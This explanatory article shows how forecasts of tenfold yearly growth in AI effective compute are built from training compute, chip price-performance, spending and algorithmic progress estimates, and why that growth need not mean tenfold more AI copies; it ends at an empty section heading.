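# Tenfold yearly growth in effective compute and the number of AI copies it could run

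## What effective compute is and how it leads to a count of AI copies

Effective compute measures the computing power behind an artificial intelligence (AI) system, counting better algorithms as well as more and faster chips. Forecasters use it because a developer can make a system more capable either by having computers perform more arithmetic or by finding methods that achieve more with the same arithmetic. Several forecasters estimate that the effective compute behind the most advanced models grows about tenfold a year. Some of them also estimate that the available chips could run millions of copies of a human-level AI at once. Because of how the two quantities are defined, ten times the effective compute usually does not mean ten times the copies.

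Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the tenfold claim in June 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of Situational Awareness. He finds that larger computers contribute about half an order of magnitude of growth a year, a factor of about 3.2, and that better algorithms contribute the same again. Together they give a factor of ten. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) multiply 4.5-fold yearly growth in the computation used for the largest training runs by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. The product is 13.5, which they report as "over 10x".

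Both versions cover only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text. They leave out later gains, such as those from teaching a model to reason step by step or use software tools. Aschenbrenner calls these gains "unhobbling" and finds them hard to place on the same scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that such gains add another factor of three a year, which would raise the total above thirtyfold.

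Aschenbrenner's forecast is also a little steeper than tenfold a year. His best guess is that effective compute will grow by five orders of magnitude between OpenAI's GPT-4 and the end of 2027, within a range of three to six. That is about eighteenfold a year over the four years the essay names, or about elevenfold a year if counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

### Training, inference and the units of arithmetic

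A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a procedure for computing with them. During training, computers work through text and repeatedly adjust the parameters until the model predicts the text well. A developer trains each model once, over weeks or months, on a large group of chips. Inference means running the finished model, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

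The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Analysts often state the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power.

Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, meaning each parameter used for that token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore needs about 100 billion FLOP per token, however many parameters it has in total. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, because it also requires calculating how to change each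 parameter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model, working on its own stream of text. Every instance uses the same parameters, so once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many instances as its chips allow without further training. This makes a population of AI copies possible.

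### Effective compute

Physical compute is the number of FLOP that chips perform, regardless of the training method. Suppose that training a model to a certain test score took 100 units of physical compute last year and takes 33 with this year's methods. A developer that uses 100 units this year gets a result that would have taken about 300 last year, so its effective compute is about 300, with last year as the reference year. If the developer also buys enough hardware to use 330 units, its effective compute is 1,000, a tenfold increase from 100 last year. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls, which is about 3 in this example.

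In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the arithmetic needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Over the same years, hardware efficiency improved elevenfold under Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement. They observed that such gains multiply, which here gives a factor of about 480.

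*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains effective compute with a graph. Training compute is on the horizontal axis and capability is on the vertical axis, and the line rises because more compute makes a model more capable. A better method shifts the whole line to the left. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and effective compute is the physical compute multiplied by that gain. The gain is the same for training runs of every size only if the old and new lines are parallel. If a method helps large runs more than small ones, the lines spread apart and the gain depends on the size of the run.

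Ho and colleagues put the same idea into equations. They let algorithms enlarge a model's parameters and data as if by compound interest, from a reference year Y₀ to the current year Y:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective parameter count and the effective amount of data. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute is C · exp((α′ + β′)(Y − Y₀)). A threefold yearly gain from better methods corresponds to α′ + β′ ≈ 1.1.

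Choosing a different reference year changes the level of effective compute but not its growth rate, while choosing a different result to measure against can change both. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that the compute needed for image recognition halves every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and about every three weeks for 88%. Effective compute is always an estimate that depends on the chosen result, unlike physical compute, which can in principle be counted.

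### Why the factors multiply

In the simple picture, a better algorithm makes every operation more useful by the same factor, no matter how many operations there are, so growth in hardware and growth in algorithms multiply. An earlier forecasting model by Epoch AI multiplies the money spent on a training run by the FLOP that a dollar buys to get "physical FLOP", then multiplies that by algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP". The hardware factor, called price-performance, is the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar of chips provides.

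For OpenAI's models, MacAskill and Moorhouse use training compute estimates of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, roughly 10,000 times as much. Threefold algorithmic gains each year for four years would multiply effective compute by about another 80. They allow a factor of only 5 to 50, because GPT-3, which came in between, seems to have brought no major new algorithms, and because GPT-4 had reportedly finished training by August 2022. They estimate that effective compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to a million in total. Aschenbrenner's estimate for the same jump is similar, at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, or about 30,000 to a million.

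Counting in orders of magnitude is convenient because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A factor of 4.5 is 0.65 orders of magnitude and a factor of 3 is 0.48. They add up to 1.13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 13.5, which is the product of 4.5 and 3.

| Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (algorithms, MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 27x |
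| 4.5x (physical training compute, MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 0.65 | 5.5 months | 91x |
| 10x (the round figure) | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1,000x |
| 13.5x (their product) | 1.13 | 3.2 months | 2,460x |

Tenfold yearly growth means that effective compute doubles every 3.6 months and increases a thousandfold in three years. Different combinations of hardware and algorithmic progress can produce this rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) reports that physical training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, effective compute grows tenfold a year if better algorithms double what each operation achieves. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that compute and algorithms complement each other in training, so one cannot project performance over many orders of magnitude from gains in only one of them.

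### From effective compute to a number of copies

The number of copies that can run at the same time comes from a separate calculation:

**population = compute available for inference ÷ compute needed per instance**

Both quantities on the right are physical, and both are rates in FLOP/s. The compute per instance is 2 FLOP, times the active parameters, times the tokens that the instance produces each second. Take chips that deliver 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the model with 50 billion active parameters, at 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Together they produce 10,000 tokens a second. If each instance works at 10 tokens a second, the chips run 1,000 instances. (Real chips manage fewer, largely because moving data in and out of memory takes time.)

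This equation does not include effective training compute. A model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor should be more capable, but the compute needed to run it depends on its active parameters, which may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. Effective training compute is linked to the count indirectly, through hardware and algorithms. Growth in hardware tends to raise the compute available for inference, because a developer can use the chips from a training run to run the model. Better algorithms can lower the compute per instance by getting the same ability out of a smaller model. Aschenbrenner cautions, however, that efficiency gains in inference may not correspond to gains in training, because some techniques reduce the compute needed to run a model but not to train it, and others do the reverse. A threefold gain in training efficiency may therefore triple the count,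 raise it by more than that, or leave it unchanged.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the term differently, defining effective compute as the research work that a stock of inference chips can supply, measured in units of human researchers. It equals the physical compute multiplied by the output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, which makes it close to a head count. The tenfold figure describes growth in effective compute for training, so using it to derive a growth rate for Tadepalli's quantity requires specifying how far training gains also reduce the compute needed to run a model.

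### Frontier population and fixed-ability population

Any count also depends on which model is being run. The frontier population is the number of instances of the newest, most capable model that given hardware can run. The fixed-ability population is the number of instances that the hardware can run at a fixed level of ability, using whichever model needs the least compute to run at that level.

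The same tenfold growth in effective compute can lead to different numbers of AI copies. Suppose a developer's chips run 1,000 instances of its best model, and over the next year its effective compute for training grows tenfold while its hardware for inference triples. If the new best model has three times as many active parameters, the chips run 1,000 instances of it, and the frontier population has not grown. If better methods have kept the compute needed to run the new model the same as for the old one, the frontier population is 3,000. The developer may also have built a small model that matches last year's best but takes a quarter of the compute to run. The chips could run 12,000 instances of that model, a twelvefold rise in the fixed-ability population.

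Published forecasts differ on whether to count copies of frontier models or of models with fixed capabilities. In Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner assumes that the cost per token of frontier models stays roughly the same, so the number of frontier copies grows roughly with the hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold capabilities fixed and put all the gains into running more copies, so their "AI population" grows about 25-fold a year. They regard this as a baseline, since developers can also use the gains to build smarter models, and they note that people tend to use models close to the frontier. Gains in training efficiency can also be very different when measured at a fixed capability level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given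 capability level falls about 60-fold a year, far faster than the threefold used in the tenfold claim.

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI output that matches one full-time person on tasks the AI can do. One instance may amount to several workers if it writes faster than a person and runs day and night, or to less than one if it needs many attempts at each task.

Which count is useful depends on its purpose. For estimating the supply of labour, the natural count is the number of instances that can do a given job, that is, a fixed-ability population. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare its growth with that of human research effort, which they put at less than 5% a year.

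How much AI could speed up research depends on the ability of the AI copies as well as their number. Aschenbrenner argues that millions of automated researchers, in place of the few hundred people at a leading laboratory, could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. Tadepalli likens efficiency gains to population growth among such researchers but treats capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, as a separate quantity. Tadepalli's reason is that no number of first-year computer science students would plausibly do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

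The frontier population when a new model is ready matters a lot for safety because it determines how many copies of a little-tested system people might have to supervise from the first day.

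## Physical compute: better chips and more money

Physical training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which accounts for most of the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for this rate.

Developers can perform more arithmetic by spending more money or by getting more for each dollar. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Together, these imply growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed growth in compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth and better chips for the rest.

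The close match may be partly a coincidence, because the trends cover different periods and chips may have improved at a different rate between 2020 and 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a historical rate of about 30% a year, which would lower the product to 4.6. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which works out to a gain in performance per dollar of about 49% a year over nine years. With either rate, the product stays within the interval of four to six.

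The trends also count arithmetic differently. The price-performance figure weights each operation by the number of bits it handles, so a chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same measured performance in both formats. Estimates of training compute count every operation equally. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on such a chip can therefore double the FLOP in a training run at the same cost, with no change in measured price-performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats in training, so some of the growth in training compute probably comes from this switch.

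### Longer training runs

Training runs have also become longer, and Epoch AI lists this as a source of growth alongside more chips and better chips. Duration enters through a simple formula:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time**

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation the run uses about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training for 90 days on the same chips would double that.

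If "cost" means the price of the chip time used, the 3.5-fold growth in cost already includes longer training runs, because renting chips for twice as long costs twice as much. Multiplying by a separate factor for duration would count the longer runs twice. That factor is needed if the calculation starts from the purchase price of the chips, since the owner can train for longer without buying more of them.

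### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. This figure rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

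Growth was much less steady than that. Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100. A forecaster would have seen almost no progress in mid-2024 and would have greatly overestimated the trend by looking only at the next eighteen months.

The average also depends on who makes the chips. Per dollar, Google's TPU v6e has about 5.9 times the peak performance of an H100 and Amazon's Trainium2 about 4.4 times, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI values the Google and Amazon chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the Nvidia price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If spending moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, measured price-performance would rise even if no chip had improved. Nvidia received most of the spending from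 2023 to 2025, which kept the average close to that of Nvidia's chips.

### Estimating the compute in a training run

Some developers report how much compute they used. Epoch AI's researchers estimate it for other models, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes their methods. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they count operations, usually with the 6ND formula from the previous section. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the utilisation and the training time. They prefer to count operations because the hardware method usually requires them to guess the utilisation. For the run on 30,000 H100s, the estimate is 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 5.8 × 10²⁵ at 50%.

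When neither method is possible, the researchers estimate compute from the run's cost or the model's benchmark scores. They sort the estimates into three grades. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones.

These margins are wide for a single model, but the trend across many models is more certain, because training compute for the top five language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020 and independent errors partly cancel. Errors shared by the newest models would still distort the trend. If the estimates for those models were all three times too high, apparent fivefold yearly growth over six years would really have been about 4.2-fold.

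The choice of models matters as well. In 2024 Epoch AI found the following growth rates for data up to May of that year:

| Models included | Period | Yearly growth in training compute (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable AI models | from 2010 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) |
| Ten largest AI models at any time | from 2010 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) |
| Ten largest AI models at any time | from 2018 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) |
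| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) |
| Ten largest language models at any time | from mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) |

Language models as a whole grew so quickly because they started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. The estimate of 4.2 for the largest models since 2018 excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3.

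The largest known training run has grown less than fivefold a year in recent years. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. GPT-4, released three and a half years before Astra, used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the largest run grew 45-fold over that period, or about threefold a year. At fivefold a year, it would have reached nearly 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

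Missing data could explain the difference. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so it may be missing a larger run. The figure for GPT-6 Astra could also be several times too low. But growth may really have slowed. If physical compute grows only threefold a year, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 3.3 instead of 2 to reach tenfold growth.

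### Counting the world's chips

Chip sales are easier to estimate than secret training runs because the companies that sell most of the chips publish their revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to divide this revenue among the types of chip Nvidia sells, then divides the revenue for each type by its estimated price. For example, at the 2024 price of about $28,000 for an H100, $28 billion of H100 revenue would correspond to about a million chips.

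The method can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell error of about 15% is small compared with the uncertainty about a typical training run.

Other companies disclose less. For Google's TPU chips, Epoch AI starts from the AI revenue of their supplier, Broadcom, and estimates the chips' price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a disclosure of how many Trainium2 chips the company had deployed, and for the Chinese company Huawei, mainly on analysts' estimates.

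Epoch AI converts all chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for sales extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. The totals count all the chips that sellers have delivered, including some that buyers have not yet installed and any that owners have retired. Retirements make little difference so far because buyers acquired most of the world's AI computing power within the last two years.

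### Training runs, laboratories and the world

The compute used in the largest training runs, the compute available to one laboratory and the world's stock of AI chips all grow quickly, but at different rates. Forecasts that use one of these rates in place of another can be badly wrong within a few years.

| What is growing | Yearly growth | Growth over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5x | 125x |
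| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 64x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | 27x |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4x | 64x |
| Computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 16x |
| Computing power of all chips sold to date, year to mid-2026 | 2.6x | 18x |

The spending figures for the two laboratories come from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

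Spending is only a rough guide to computing power. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that researchers convert these figures to computing power by assuming that OpenAI added Nvidia chips each year in about the proportions in which Nvidia sold them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's estimated computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then to 1.7 million, about fourfold a year. Computing power grew faster than power capacity, which roughly tripled each year, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

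By similar reasoning, Anthropic's computing power should have grown faster than its spending. But Anthropic rents most of its chips, and the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, so some of the extra money went to higher prices. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It spent less than $15 billion on all its compute in 2025.

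Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. OpenAI probably used the most, but Google DeepMind may have used more, since its estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. These totals include chips for research, training and inference.

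Worldwide, growth is slower. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success and the H100's arrival set off a surge in demand. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reaches customers.

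The world's total stock of chips grows at a different rate from yearly sales, because it includes everything sold in earlier years. Suppose chipmakers sell 10 units of computing power in the first year, and sales then grow 2.5-fold a year to 25, 62.5 and about 156. The total sold reaches 10, 35, 97.5 and 254 units, so it grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold. Its growth rate falls towards that of sales as the early years make up a smaller share of the total.

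The real total has followed a similar path. Epoch AI earlier found that it had grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. It tripled in 2025 and rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). Unless sales speed up again, a forecast that assumes 3.3-fold yearly growth will overstate the number of chips.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million. If quarterly sales have since grown 2.5-fold a year, the total sold reached about 31 million by the end of June 2026 and will be just under 50 million at the end of the year.

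### Why the number of copies follows the chips

The number of copies a developer can run depends on the chips available for inference, not on the size of the training run. The developer can load the finished model onto any suitable chips with enough memory, including chips that weren't used to train it.

Training runs can grow faster than a lab's stock of chips, because the lab can train for longer or devote a larger share of its chips to one run. For example, a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents might train its best model on 100,000 of them for 50 days. A year later, it might have 3 million and train its next model on 400,000 for 60 days. Training compute would have grown 4.8-fold, but the lab's total computing power would only have tripled. If the new model needed as much compute per copy as the old one, the lab could run three times as many copies.

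Laboratories have had room to expand training runs in this way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025 and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Moving chips from research to inference would also allow more copies, but a laboratory that already uses half its chips for inference can at most double the number of copies this way, and only once.

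How fast the number of copies at a single laboratory can grow depends on the growth of its own computing power, which was about fourfold a year at OpenAI. Worldwide, it depends on the growth of all installed chips, most recently about 2.6-fold a year. A laboratory's computing power can keep growing faster than the world's only while its share of the world's chips rises.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) projects that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce from a model of fixed size will grow 3.4-fold a year, faster than the 2.6-fold rise in the latest year. This is in line with its estimate for growth in computing power. Measures that also account for memory can give higher growth, such as Li's 4.6-fold for AI agents.

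If the compute per copy stays the same, three years of fivefold yearly growth would multiply the number of copies by 125, while three years of 2.6-fold yearly growth would multiply it by about 18. A forecaster who projected the number of copies from the growth of training runs would therefore overestimate it about sevenfold.

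## Algorithmic progress and how it is combined with compute

Physical compute is growing fivefold a year, so algorithms have to contribute another factor of two for effective compute to grow tenfold. Most estimates of algorithmic progress are near or above twofold a year, but they range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, depending on which models researchers compare and at what scale.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include better training data, because a model that learns from well-chosen text needs less compute to reach a given result. Since the term covers more than algorithms, Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on effective compute, prefers "software progress."

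### Fitting a scaling law to past models

The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size and the amount of data it learned from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of unfamiliar text. The term A/N^α is the error from too few parameters, and B/D^β is the error from too few training tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly these errors shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable.

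This formula contains no date, so it cannot describe progress over time. Ho and colleagues therefore replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which gives:

L = E + (A/N^α) · exp(−r_N(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · exp(−r_D(Y − Y₀))

Here r_N and r_D are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two errors between the reference year Y₀ and the year Y. Dividing each rate by its exponent gives the growth rates of effective parameters (r_N/α) and effective data (r_D/β). Because the exponents are small, a developer would need many more parameters or tokens to reduce the error even slightly, so a small yearly reduction from better methods is equivalent to a large increase in compute.

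Ho and colleagues fitted this law to the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of English text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version omits E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data. Its fitted values are α = 0.068, r_N = 0.004, β = 0.040 and r_D = 0.036. Effective parameters then grow at a rate of about 0.06 a year and effective data at 0.90, which add up to 0.96. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore falls by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, and halves every nine months or slightly less.

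Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold progress a year. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The split between parameters and data is even less certain, because neither r_N nor r_D differs significantly from zero on its own and only their combined effect is stable.

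The interval is wide partly because developers introduced better methods and larger models at the same time, which makes it hard to tell statistically which change lowered the loss. The formula also assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. If the most skilled developers also train the largest models, some of the effect of their skill is wrongly attributed to model size. According to Anson Ho, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

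The estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency when compounded over about a decade. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and note that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

### Retraining old models to find the gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

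The researchers next trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute they use for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold.

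On this account, most of the measured progress came from two ideas that became more valuable as developers scaled up, and much less came from a steady supply of new ideas. But the largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho points out that the conclusion depends on extrapolating trends by about five orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023 and does not test improvements in data.

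Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did test the effect of training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Replacing the oldest data with the newest reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and replacing the oldest method with the newest reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the component experiments, the combined gain is well below the product of the separate gains (44-fold).

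Patel and Han expect their rate to be lower than the rate for leading models, because some methods help only at larger scale and their experiment left out synthetic data and several other improvements. But selecting text carefully may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

Another small-scale measurement comes from a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares the contest's records with the original GPT-2 and finds progress of about 1.6-fold a year with the data held fixed, or roughly 2.2-fold with better data included. The contest's founder has said that some of the winning techniques are unlikely to work on larger models.

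### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve a mathematics problem, so other researchers have measured progress with benchmarks. A single benchmark covers only a few years before the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They related the score to training compute F as follows:

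capability = k · ln(F) + b

k measures how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share methods. The average estimate was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

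The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using one Llama generation at a time gives a fourfold, fivefold or 20-fold gain, and statistical error widens the range to between no progress and a 50-fold gain. The method also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, because there was too little data to test this.

Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress have risen. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* still gives threefold a year for training techniques and data. In a February 2026 essay, Anson Ho's best guess was about tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold, after counting all training, including what follows pretraining. Ho admits that this is hard to reconcile with the models themselves. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet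 tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. The same essay also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores much higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies progress of only twofold to fivefold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources nearly agree on a rate of algorithmic progress of threefold or fourfold a year: Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is weaker than it looks because *The Price of Progress* covers the cost of running models, not of training them.

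### Catching up and pushing the frontier

MIRI's 60-fold estimate measures how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing level of ability with less compute. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of score thresholds, the analysis picks out the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to show how quickly the minimum compute fell.

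The main results for individual thresholds range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall a year. A weighted average on a log scale gives 57-fold, rounded to 60, while the median is 16-fold. Without the 30,000-fold result, the same weights give an average of about 25-fold, so the median is a better summary of the data. The study's overall judgement is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold.

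Critics objected that some of the lines exaggerate progress because they start from unusually inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which their developers trained with a great deal of compute. Rerunning the analysis without those models lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Other objections are harder to test. Newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and newer models often reason at length before answering, so they use some of the compute saved in training each time they run. Many leading models were also left out because they have no reliable compute estimate, which could make progress look slower or faster.

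A direct comparison gives some support to a high rate of algorithmic progress. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to training efficiency improving about 40-fold a year.

Catching up can be this fast because other developers know that the result is possible, may know how to achieve it, and can train their own models on the first model's output. This last technique, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, while using about 3% of BERT's training compute.

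A saving of that kind does not carry over to the frontier. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train the best existing model, and a competitor distils it into an equally good one with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 33 times less compute. The competitor cannot use 10²⁵ FLOP on the same technique to match a model that would otherwise take 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because there is no better model to learn from. Forecasts of what the next large training run will achieve therefore need the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier, and neither the 60-fold nor the 16-fold figure should go into the tenfold calculation.

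### Gains after pretraining

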